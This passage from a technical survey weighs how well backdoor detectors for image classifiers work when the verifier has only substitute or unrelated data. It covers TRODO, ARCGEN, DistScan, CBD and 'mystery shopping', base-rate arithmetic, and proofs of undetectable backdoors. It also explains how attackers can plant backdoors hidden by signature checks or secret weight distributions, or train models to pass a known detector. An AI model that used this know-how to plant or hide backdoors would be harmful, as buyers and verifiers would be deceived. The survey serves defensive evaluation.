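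This is because FID compares two sets of pictures and doesn't measure anything about the suspect model. TRODO's accuracy also depends on the number of classes, how confident models of this kind are on unfamiliar pictures, and how much clean models of this kind vary. These factors stay the same within a column of the table, so the substitutes there differ mainly in their pictures, but between columns they all change along with the FID.

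An FID of 118 may also mean something different for digits than for faces, which are closer to the photographs that Inception was trained on. In the TRODO paper, Mirzaei and colleagues don't report how many images they used to compute the FIDs, or whether they computed them before or after distorting the images. Someone who computes an FID of 90 for their own collection therefore can't safely compare it with those in the table.

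FID is best used here to rank substitute datasets for a single task, comparing each with a stand-in for the training data. Small differences in score mean little.

### One collection with several jobs

Mirzaei and colleagues used each substitute dataset to provide the probe inputs and to set the perturbation size and threshold. They also describe training the clean reference model on the substitute dataset. Switching from Tiny ImageNet to SVHN would then change all three places where shift can enter, and we can't tell from the accuracy alone which change mattered.

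The published settings for ResNet-18 vary little across the four collections, with the perturbation limit ranging from 0.0476 to 0.0491 and the threshold from 1.134 to 1.163. On MNIST, replacing Fashion-MNIST with STL-10 changes both settings by less than 1%, yet accuracy falls by 24 points. If these settings produced the results in the table, most of that drop must come from how the suspect models respond to the new images.

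Mirzaei and colleagues again report only accuracy, so it is still unclear whether misses or false alarms increase. The difference matters to a buyer and affects the choice of remedy, because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

The threshold can also be unsuitable when the reference model is trained on the same collection that the probe inputs come from. Distorted Tiny ImageNet pictures are near-OOD for a reference model trained on Tiny ImageNet, but they may be far-OOD for a suspect model that classifies traffic signs. A clean model trained on public traffic signs would be a better reference, because the probe inputs would be roughly as far from its training data as from the suspect model's. A change that raises every model's score on those pictures would then raise the threshold as well.

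STL-10's success on CIFAR-10 also needs careful interpretation because the two datasets share nine of their ten classes, including ships, horses and trucks. A distorted STL-10 truck is much like a distorted CIFAR-10 truck, so using STL-10 is close to having clean CIFAR-10 samples. A buyer of a medical or industrial classifier is unlikely to find a public dataset that matches the private one so well.

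### A row that doesn't fit

A more serious problem is that the Tiny ImageNet row exactly repeats the results of the TRODO version that has clean samples from the training distribution. The row should match the results of TRODO-Zero, which uses distorted Tiny ImageNet pictures and no clean samples. TRODO-Zero's accuracies, in the order of the table's columns, are 82.7%, 75.5%, 84.8%, 73.2% and 80.9%. The appendix doesn't explain the discrepancy.

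It seems likely that the Tiny ImageNet row came from a different experiment and the other three rows used the substitutes as probe inputs. It is less likely that all four rows used clean samples as probe inputs and the substitutes only determined the settings, because the settings barely differ and could hardly cause differences of 24 points.

If TRODO-Zero's results replace that row, the lower FID still goes with the higher accuracy in 24 of the 30 comparisons, with one tie. The practical advice changes more, because choosing by FID would give an average accuracy of 84.6%, less than the 86.1% from always using STL-10. Tiny ImageNet has a slightly lower FID than STL-10 when measured against CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, but its accuracy would be 14, 10 and 6.5 points lower, respectively.

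If the printed row comes from tests with clean samples, three substitutes did better than those samples: Fashion-MNIST and SVHN on MNIST models, and STL-10 on CIFAR-10 models. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that the closest data is always the best. TRODO needs images on which confidence starts low and rises easily in backdoored models but not in clean ones. Resemblance to the training data may help with that, but doesn't guarantee it.

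A better experiment would test every combination of four collections for the probe inputs and four for the threshold, which gives 16 combinations per training set. Reporting detection and false alarm rates separately would show whether the choice of probe inputs or the choice of threshold data causes each type of error.

### Reference models trained on other classes

*ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) directly tested shift in the reference models. The verifier first trains many clean and backdoored reference models. ARCGEN then learns to detect backdoors by optimising a set of synthetic inputs, called queries, together with a small network that takes the models' class probabilities as input. To check a new model, the verifier only needs to run the queries and collect the probabilities, so black-box access is enough.

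Two additional training goals are meant to stop the detector from relying on the architecture. First, an auxiliary network is trained to predict a model's architecture from its features, and ARCGEN adjusts the features until this becomes difficult. Second, ARCGEN makes the features of models with the same backdoor but different architectures more similar.

In the standard setup, the verifier has 45% of the original training set and the attacker has the other 55%, so there is no shift in the data. To create one, Yang and colleagues trained the reference models on ten ImageNet classes and the models under test on ten different ones. The table compares the AUROC with and without this shift for models backdoored with a BadNets patch:

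| Architecture under test | Among the reference models? | Same classes | Different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Yes | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.879 | 0.904 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Yes | 0.944 | 0.876 |
| SENet-18 | No | 0.884 | 0.802 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.939 | 0.826 |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 0.810 | 0.725 |
| ViT-B/32 | No | 0.796 | 0.734 |
| ViT-L/32 | No | 0.881 | 0.808 |

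The average fell from 0.908 to 0.893 for architectures that the verifier had also used, and from 0.862 to 0.779 for the others. A change of classes seems to lower the average more when the architecture is also new. Some of the smaller differences may be due to the particular classes, since the result for ResNet-18 improved.

ARCGEN still beats MNTD, an earlier detector that also learns from reference models, as Yang and colleagues emphasise. But a verifier also needs to know the absolute values. An AUROC of 0.73 means that in more than a quarter of comparisons between a clean and a backdoored model, the detector rates the clean one as more suspicious.

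The AUROCs for single architectures are also somewhat optimistic, because they allow each architecture its own threshold. Pooling all eight architectures gives an AUROC with different classes of 0.761 for BadNets and 0.736 for Blended backdoors. The BadNets figure is well below 0.822, the average of the eight separate values. This would happen if clean models of one architecture tend to score as high as backdoored models of another, so that no single threshold works for both.

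The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reference models, because ARCGEN optimises its queries on them, so changing the models also changes the queries. The shift is also mild, since both sets contain ten ImageNet classes. ARCGEN requires a fixed number of classes, so before using a detector trained on ten-class models to test a 43-class traffic-sign classifier, the verifier must retrain it with new reference models. Yang and colleagues normally train 1,536 reference models per dataset, which takes 48 hours on eight graphics processors.

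A change in architecture can reduce detection accuracy as much as a change in data. On GTSRB models with BadNets backdoors, MNTD had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.97 for architectures it was trained on, but between 0.52 and 0.57 for three others, even though the classes were the same. ULPs, a similar detector, fell to 0.32 on EfficientNet-B0. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rates clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones, which changing the threshold can't correct.

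ARCGEN scored 0.62 on the same EfficientNet models when its reference models were a simple convolutional network, SENet-18 and ResNet-18. Replacing the simple network with MobileNetV2 raised the score to 0.90, perhaps because MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet use the same kind of building block. Matching the reference models to the suspect model can therefore help a lot, even without adding more of them. But EfficientNet may simply be difficult on this task, since MM-BD, which doesn't use reference models, scored only 0.49.

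Differences in the attack mattered less in one test. The backdoored reference models were trained only with triggers that were random patterns of varying size and transparency, but ARCGEN also detected SIG backdoors, whose triggers are faint stripes across the whole picture. On MNIST, its AUROC for SIG was between 0.88 and 0.97, higher than for BadNets on each of the five architectures tested.

### Class frequencies that imitate a backdoor

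In some tests, a difference in the data unrelated to any backdoor produces the signal the verifier is looking for. One example is DistScan, the detector from *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, which checks models that find and label several objects in a picture. Such a model first proposes many overlapping boxes, each with a class, then deletes the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS).

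DistScan runs the model on a few hundred clean images and counts the classes of the boxes before that step. It turns the counts into shares $\hat B$ and compares them with the shares $\hat R$ of each class in the training data, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(\hat B, \hat R) = \tfrac12 \sum_c \hat B_c \ln\frac{\hat B_c}{M_c} + \tfrac12 \sum_c \hat R_c \ln\frac{\hat R_c}{M_c}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(\hat B + \hat R)$$

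The divergence is 0 if the shares are equal. A backdoor should raise it, because poisoning makes the model predict some classes too often or too rarely even without the trigger. In the paper's experiments, attacks that relabel objects increased the predicted share of the target class.

The shares also depend on what the images contain. In an invented example, the training data has 50% cars, 30% pedestrians and 20% cyclists. A backdoored model that misclassifies a fifth of the cars and pedestrians as cyclists would predict 40%, 24% and 36% on images with the same mix, giving a divergence of 0.016. A perfectly accurate clean model tested on images from a city with many cyclists, where the mix is 20%, 30% and 50%, would have a divergence of 0.066. That is four times as high, and the clean model would also seem to favour cyclists.

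DistScan's designers acknowledge that class imbalance can cause shifts unrelated to a backdoor, but they don't measure how many false alarms it produces. They did vary how they chose the clean images. This table shows the resulting accuracy for Faster R-CNN, one of their two main architectures, on two public datasets:

| Images given to the model | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images, chosen at random | 67.6% | 68.5% |
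| Whole images, ten objects of each class | 67.6% | 77.8% |
| Single objects cut out of images, ten of each class | 96.3% | 95.4% |

Balancing the classes made no difference on VOC and helped somewhat on COCO. Cropping helped much more with Faster R-CNN, whose classifier is trained on cropped regions, so cropped objects resemble its training inputs. YOLOv5 is trained on whole images, and cropping lowered accuracy on VOC from 100% to 88.9%. All of these images came from the right dataset, so even in-distribution images can be the wrong probe inputs if the verifier doesn't present them in the right form.

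Class imbalance may still cause false alarms despite these results, because the researchers chose each method's threshold to give the highest accuracy on the models they were evaluating. If a change in class mix raises every model's divergence by the same amount, raising the threshold by that amount keeps the accuracy the same, as in the worked example. A verifier who had set the threshold before the change would get false alarms.

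A verifier with unrelated images couldn't use DistScan unchanged. If the images contain no cars, pedestrians or cyclists, each class's share of the training data is not a sensible baseline, because the model's answers depend on chance resemblances to those classes. A better baseline would be the answers of clean reference models on the same images. Those models would need training data with class frequencies similar to the tested model's, because class imbalance could otherwise be mistaken for poisoning, as it might be with HTell.

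### Repairing a model needs better data

An older line of work asks how well substitute data serves to remove a backdoor. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (not either of the Chens who studied FID), tested this with a repair method called I-BAU. Given a set $B$ of labelled images, it solves

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

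The inner part searches for a pattern $\delta$ that causes errors on all the images, as trigger inversion does. The outer part retrains the weights $\theta$ to give the right label $y_i$ despite the pattern.

They repaired traffic-sign classifiers with clean images, with images from another traffic-sign collection, and with three kinds of synthetic images. The simplest synthetic ones came from optimising pixels, as in DeepInspect. A method called GMI instead searches the outputs of an image generator for pictures that the model assigns to each class. Their own method, FRED, does the same but also requires the model's predictions to be stable under small changes to the pictures or the weights. Averaging their results over eight attacks gives:

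| Images used for repair | Accuracy afterwards | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images of the same signs | 96.6% | 4.5% |
| Another traffic-sign collection | 63.2% | 32.0% |
| Synthetic, optimised pixels | 62.8% | 25.9% |
| Synthetic, GMI | 88.1% | 21.9% |
| Synthetic, FRED | 93.0% | 7.1% |

Before the repair, accuracy was between 94% and 98% and the attack success rate was close to 100%. Repairing with real photographs of traffic signs from elsewhere worked about as badly as repairing with synthetic noise, and much worse than repairing with FRED's images. Against WaNet, the photographs left a classifier with 26% accuracy.

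Chen and colleagues also used a stronger generator to make synthetic images that looked almost perfect. Although these images resembled the training data, the attack still succeeded more than ten times as often after a repair with them as after a repair with clean images.

But this evidence is about repair, and detection has different requirements. Repair changes the weights, so wrong labels do lasting damage. The labels for the other traffic-sign collection came from the backdoored model, and some classes got few images or none. Detection tests don't change the weights, and many don't use labels. They can also succeed with a rough substitute for the trigger, while a repair has to undo the effect of the real one, so images that are useless for repair may still work for detection. But detection can also produce false alarms, which have no equivalent in repair, so images that work for repair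 may still make clean models look suspicious.

One of their measurements bears on detection. The pattern that the inner search found had a norm, or size, of 41.4 on clean images, 32.2 on images from GMI and 35.7 on images from the stronger generator. The model's predictions on the synthetic images were easier to change, so the search could find an ordinary weakness instead of the trigger. FRED's stability requirement brought the norm back up to 39.2.

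Trigger inversion would face the same difficulty with any probe inputs on which the model's predictions are easily changed. Clean classes would need smaller changes than usual, so the backdoored class would stand out less. A verifier can measure how easily predictions change on clean reference models, without the provider's data, and this may be more informative than how closely the probe images resemble the training data.

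### Where feature cosine similarity stands

None of the experiments above shows how detection errors vary with the feature cosine similarity between probe inputs and training data. Mirzaei and colleagues report only FID for their substitutes. The other three papers use cosine measures for different purposes. ARCGEN extracts features from whole models and uses cosine distance to bring those of models with the same backdoor closer together. FRED uses cosine similarity to check how much a classifier's outputs change when a synthetic image is perturbed. DistScan also tested cosine distance for comparing class frequencies, but Jensen–Shannon divergence worked better.

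It is therefore unknown whether feature cosine similarity would rank substitute collections better or worse than FID. The 20 combinations in the TRODO table would be a good test, since all the datasets are public and the accuracies and FIDs are already available. Researchers would first have to rerun the Tiny ImageNet row, and they would have to report the pairwise and mean-vector forms of cosine similarity separately.

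## What a passed test can establish

A test on a delivered model may find a pattern that makes the model assign most images to one class. The verifier can check this by applying the pattern to new images. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may be clean or the test may have missed the backdoor. How much a pass establishes therefore depends on the test's detection rate. Proving that no backdoor exists is harder still, because the proof has to cover every trigger an attacker could have chosen.

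### Base rates

Suppose that 1% of the models a verifier checks have backdoors, and that the test has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. For 10,000 models, this gives:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models have backdoors, so a flagged model has about a 15% chance of being backdoored. A model that passed has a 10 in 9,415 chance, or about 0.1%.

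The same calculation works for any starting probability if we use odds. With $d$ for the detection rate and $a$ for the false alarm rate,

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-a}$$

Here a pass multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, and a flag multiplies them by $d/a$, which is 18. If 20% of the models had backdoors instead of 1%, a flagged model would have an 82% chance of being backdoored, and a passed one 2.6%. Nobody knows what share of models on the market have backdoors, so a buyer has to guess it from what they know about the provider.

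All of this assumes that the two error rates hold for the provider's models. Distribution shift can change both, as can an attacker who knows the test. The table keeps the share of backdoored models at 1%:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Backdoored, if flagged | Backdoored, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 26% | 3.4% | 0.14% |
| 64% | 5% | 11% | 0.38% |
| 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 0.91% |

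The second and third rows use error rates like those in the earlier example of shifted scores. The last row uses HTell's usual false alarm rate and its detection rate on CIFAR-10 models whose attacker froze the head. Against that attacker, a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.91%.

An attacker could go further and retrain the model until it passes the published test. The test would detect none of these models but would still reject some clean ones, so a model that passed would be slightly more likely to have a backdoor (1.05%) than an untested one.

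Khilar gives a real example of a false alarm rate that did not carry over to models trained differently. The detector's threshold was the highest score among held-out clean models, all trained with the same recipe. When Khilar tested six clean models from other recipes, the detector flagged two. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and their scores were only 5% and 6% above the threshold. With a false alarm rate of one in three, a flagged model in the example above would have less than a 3% chance of being backdoored.

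Khilar fixed this by rescaling the changes that fine-tuning had made to each model's weights. The detector then flagged none of the six clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored ones. But with only six clean models, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends to about 46%.

A second test helps only if it catches backdoors that the first one misses. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent, a model that passes both has about a 0.01% chance of being backdoored. If both tests miss the same backdoors, for example because both look for a small patch, the probability stays at about 0.1%. For large pre-trained models, where existing data-free detectors mostly fail, a verifier may not have a usable detection rate to put into the formula.

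### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attacker can make a backdoor impossible in principle to detect. They compare an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one that returns a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

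The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifiers produced by the two training algorithms apart. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. For any efficient test $T$, a backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ and an honestly trained one $h$, the definition requires

$$\big|\Pr[T \text{ flags } \tilde h] - \Pr[T \text{ flags } h]\big| \approx 0$$

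The detection rate is the probability that the test flags a model with a backdoor, and the false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a model without one. If the two rates are equal, a pass doesn't change the odds that the model has a backdoor.

Their first result applies to any classifier and concerns verifiers who can only query the model. It uses digital signatures, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature with a public key. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and if the signature is valid, it overrides the classifier's normal answer. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature.

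Without the secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, which most of modern cryptography also assumes. The provider's clean data would therefore not help a verifier with query access against this attack, because no choice of probe inputs would help.

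A verifier with the weights is better off, because inspecting them would easily reveal the signature check, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. But the verifier still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail even on a model whose structure looks suspicious.

The second result covers verifiers with full access, including the weights and the training data, but only for two kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only what comes after it. In the first kind, called random Fourier features, the classifier is

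$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and training sets only the $w_i$. The attacker draws the random numbers from a different distribution, which looks normal but has a hidden regularity in one secret direction. Adding the secret to an input shifts each bracket by about a half, up to whole numbers. Since $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

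Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers consider these problems so hard that they use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

In the second kind of network, which uses ReLU units, the attacker gives the random weights a little extra variance in a secret direction that involves only a few input values. Finding such a direction is called sparse PCA. Its assumed difficulty rests on that of the planted clique problem, which is to detect whether someone has hidden a fully connected group of nodes in a large random graph.

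### What this means for ordinary poisoned models

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. When the verifier has the model's weights, their theorems support this conclusion only for the two kinds of network above, which do not include a ResNet-18 trained end to end on traffic signs.

The theorems also show that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Poisoning the training set, as in BadNets, doesn't guarantee undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues write that data poisoning probably isn't undetectable, because earlier defences found traces of it in a network's features. High detection rates on poisoned models are therefore compatible with the theorems, but they don't carry over to an attacker who uses cryptography.

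Later work has extended the theory to other networks, but each result has conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on a cryptographic technique that is far too slow for practical use. Eggen and colleagues work with ordinary trained image classifiers but only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of undetectability, but it compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has noise added to its weights.

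Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger property for some deep networks. The weights of clean and backdoored models have almost the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help to distinguish them. The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers not to stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs to be whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner find two very different inputs with nearly the same output, which could help someone get past a face-recognition system, for instance, but it doesn't send inputs to a chosen class.

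Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the random Fourier features attack. The backdoor is undetectable, but people without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's own, so the backdoor gives the attacker no advantage over them.

If a test can't rule out a backdoor, the buyer can try to prevent one or make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the provider prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the attacker manipulates only those in the full-access constructions. They see this as suitable for a provider that only rents out computing power. A provider that also contributes its own expertise is much harder to check, and private training data would presumably make it harder still.

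Smoothing the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of each input neutralises any trigger much smaller than the noise, even if nobody has detected the trigger. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

The cryptographic results depend on limits to the verifier's computing power. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) study what backdoor detection can achieve with unlimited computing power but no knowledge of the attack.

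In their setup, clean training examples come from a distribution $P_0$. An attacker may replace a share $\gamma$ of them with examples from another distribution, $P_b$. The detector gets the trained model and some clean samples, and has to decide whether the attacker did so. Its risk is the average of its two error rates:

$$R = \tfrac12\,(\text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate})$$

Guessing gives a risk of ½. A universal detector must keep the risk below some limit $\alpha$ for every pair of distributions that differ enough. Pichler and colleagues require the total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_b$ to be at least $1-\beta$. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example, so a small $\beta$ should make the problem easy.

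They prove that universal detection is impossible if the number of possible training examples, which they call the alphabet size $|X|$, is infinite. For any detector, there is then a clean distribution and an attack on which it does no better than guessing. For a finite alphabet, the number of training examples $N$ has to satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|X|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

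For large alphabets, this is roughly a constant times the square root of $\beta|X|$. The birthday problem helps explain why. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all possible examples, and backdoored examples evenly over a random thousandth of them. If we don't know which thousandth, we can detect the backdoored examples only by seeing them repeat more often than clean ones would. If there are 10,000 possible backdoored examples, a repeat becomes likely after about 120 draws, and this number grows with the square root of the number of possibilities.

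With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the formula gives about 60 training examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. It gives more than $10^{942}$ for MNIST and more than $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000.

In the proof, the detector can see the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. Even this detector fails, so a detector with only the model and a few clean samples also fails. The same is true of a verifier with only the model and unrelated photographs, which has even less information.

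These huge numbers come from counting every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like noise. Real traffic signs occupy a tiny part of that space, and real attackers tend to use triggers such as patches or faint patterns. A detector that builds in such knowledge isn't universal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Pichler and colleagues say detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that its designers have to make assumptions about the attacker or the data. A passed test is therefore evidence against the kinds of backdoor the test was designed for, and any report of it should state those assumptions.

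They also prove a positive result for small alphabets. If the detector has the training set and knows the clean distribution, it can keep its risk below $\alpha$ whenever

$$\alpha > 2|X|\exp\!\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}{|X|^2}\right)$$

With ten possible examples, 10% poisoning, and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before, about 26,500 training examples are enough. Most real tasks have more than ten possible examples.

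The paper also connects this to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A detector with the training set and some clean samples has to decide whether both came from the same distribution, which is OOD detection applied to whole datasets instead of single images. OOD detection is called learnable for a family of distributions if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error as the number of clean samples grows, at a rate that holds for the whole family.

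Pichler and colleagues prove that if OOD detection is learnable in this sense, a detector with enough clean samples does almost as well as one that knows both $P_0$ and $P_b$ exactly. The converse also holds. The result doesn't help the buyer of the traffic-sign classifier, who has neither the training set nor the clean samples. In the theory, clean samples replace knowledge of the clean distribution, which unrelated photographs can't do.

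The same paper criticises almost all evaluations of defences for testing only backdoored models and not reporting how often the defences flag clean ones. Without that false alarm rate, the base-rate example can't be used to calculate the probability that a flagged model is backdoored. If the rate were 90%, the same as the detection rate, neither a flag nor a pass would change the probability that a model is backdoored.

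### A guarantee for some triggers

A test can still be guaranteed to find backdoors of a limited kind. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes its method as the first certified backdoor detector. The method relies on the fact that many triggers change the image only a little and still work when noise is added. If a triggered image is close to the original, and the model assigns a large region around the triggered image to the target class, then adding noise to the original should often produce an image in that region.

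CBD takes one image from each of the $K$ classes and adds random noise to it 1,024 times. For each image $x_k$, it records the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each class, as a vector $p(x_k)$. It then averages these vectors and takes the largest entry, called the local dominant probability (LDP):

$$s = \max_j \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_j(x_k)$$

A clean four-class model that keeps every noisy copy in its original class has an LDP of 0.25. If a backdoored model moves 40% of the copies from classes 1, 2 and 3 to class 4, its LDP is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

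To set the threshold, the verifier trains $N$ clean reference models, which the paper calls shadow models, and computes the LDP of each. If $r$ of them have a lower LDP than the suspect model, the conformal p-value is

$$q = 1 - \frac{1 + \min(r,\,N-m)}{N-m+1}$$

and CBD flags the model if $q$ is at most 0.05. The number $m$ allows the verifier to treat the $m$ highest reference values as outliers. With 100 reference models and $m = 0$, the suspect's LDP has to exceed at least 95 of theirs. With $m = 20$, it has to exceed only 76.

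The guarantee says that CBD will flag a backdoored model if

$$\Delta < \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-s^*) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the $K$ images, measured as a Euclidean length, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The threshold $s^*$ comes from the reference models, and $\pi$ is the lowest share, across the $K$ images, of noisy triggered copies that the model still assigns to the target class. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 1$, $s^* = 0.4$ and $\pi = 0.95$, CBD is guaranteed to detect any trigger with a length below about 1.9. If noise disturbs the trigger more, so that $\pi = 0.7$, the limit falls to about 0.78.

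Apart from small errors in estimating the LDP, a pass therefore rules out every backdoor that meets this condition, however the attacker planted it.

Xiang and colleagues measured how many attacks the guarantee covers. For each of four datasets, they trained 50 models with random faint triggers of length 0.75 or less. If colours run from 0 to 1, that is about 3.5 colour steps per value on a 32 × 32 picture. The best results were:

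| Dataset | Certified | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

For BadNets patches, which change a few pixels a lot, the highest certified rates were 15% on GTSRB, 65% on SVHN and 25% on CIFAR-10. The guarantee doesn't cover models with several triggers or target classes, or WaNet, whose warping fails under noise.

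The best certified rates also come from discarding a fifth of the reference values as outliers, which raises the guaranteed upper limit on the false alarm rate. With many reference models, that limit is 5% if no values are discarded, but 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24% if a fifth are. In the tests with patches, CBD wrongly flagged 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 models at this setting.

Unequal class sizes don't seem to cause false alarms, although they might with HTell. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 clean SVHN models on 3,000 images per class and 20 more with an extra 4,400 images in one class. The average LDP was 0.445 for the models with equal classes and 0.429 for the others.

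### CBD without clean data

As published, CBD needs clean images to train the reference models, typically 5,000 of them. If a verifier trains those models on OOD data instead, the verifier loses the limit on false alarms. That limit assumes that, for any threshold, a reference model's LDP is at least as likely to exceed it as the LDP of a clean model from the provider. Xiang and colleagues found that this assumption held on all four datasets, and they attribute this to the reference models' small training sets, which tend to raise their LDPs.

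CBD's bound on false positives is not guaranteed to hold for models trained on different data from the reference models. If the provider's task is harder than the public one, the provider's clean models may have higher LDPs than the reference models, and CBD would flag too many of them. The reference models must also have the same number of classes, $K$, as the provider's model, because the lowest possible LDP is $1/K$.

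The detection guarantee still holds after this change, because it applies to any threshold the reference models produce, but it may cover far fewer triggers. In the example above, raising $s^*$ from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the maximum trigger length it covers from 1.9 to 1.1. Similarly, when Xiang and colleagues trained the reference models on only 100 images per class, detection of patches on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to 35%, and the certified rate fell from 25% to zero.

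The $K$ images could also be unrelated photographs, as long as the model assigns one to each class. The guarantee would then cover only triggers that work on those photographs. A trigger that works only on traffic signs would have a low $\pi$ on them, so the model could pass with its backdoor intact.

### When the trigger is ordinary content

CBD's guarantee covers only small changes to an image, so it doesn't extend to semantic backdoors. For example, Berta and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with pictures of fruit and vegetables added to the horse class. The model recognises horses as usual but also classifies fruit as horses.

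A chosen probe set may not contain the trigger. If one in 10,000 pictures in a public collection contains it, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including any of them. Even if the sample includes one, the verifier might not notice the trigger's effect, because a CIFAR-10 model has no correct label for a picture of fruit.

Unrelated images may still help a little. Berta and colleagues found that backdoored models often assigned unfamiliar images in general to the poisoned class, not only images of the kind the attacker chose. But clean models also assign far more unfamiliar images to some classes than to others, so a verifier would need clean reference models to tell whether a class is poisoned.

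The "mystery shopping" method is the fullest form of this comparison with reference models. An authority poses as a customer, then trains 14 clean models with the same data and recipe it gave the provider. It also trains 14 poisoned models, each with a randomly chosen kind of unrelated image added to a randomly chosen class in the training data.

The authority then runs pairs of models on the same inputs. For each input, it computes the cosine distance between the two models' logits. It defines the distance between the models as the standard deviation of these cosine distances over all inputs. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models, and the authority chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean and poisoned models.

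The inputs can be clean test images, random noise, or images that the authority generates from the suspect model. To generate an image, the authority starts from a training image and searches for features that are as different as possible from that image's features but that the model still assigns to the same class. A generator network then turns those features into a picture. For the model with the fruit backdoor, the pictures generated for the horse class looked like fruit.

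The table gives Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, for ResNet-18 models. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes:

| Method and inputs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery shopping, test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Mystery shopping, generated images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
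| Mystery shopping, random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

K-Arm searches for small triggers and does little better than guessing. Each value comes from only 28 models, so the true value could be about 0.80 even when the measured value is a perfect 1.00.

The first and third rows differ only in their probe inputs. Replacing the test images with noise lowered J in every column, even though the reference models were trained with exactly the right data and recipe. On a face-recognition task, J with noise was −0.43, which is worse than guessing. Berta and colleagues didn't try photographs from an unrelated collection, which would be the most useful comparison for a verifier with only OOD data.

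Inputs from other sources can reveal more than clean images when an attacker has trained the model to behave normally on the data that most tests rely on. In another experiment, the provider knew the detection method and trained the poisoned model to give nearly the same logits as a clean one on the training data. On a mixed set of 50 models, 15 of them made this way, J was 0.48 with test images and 0.72 with generated ones, using 180 reference models.

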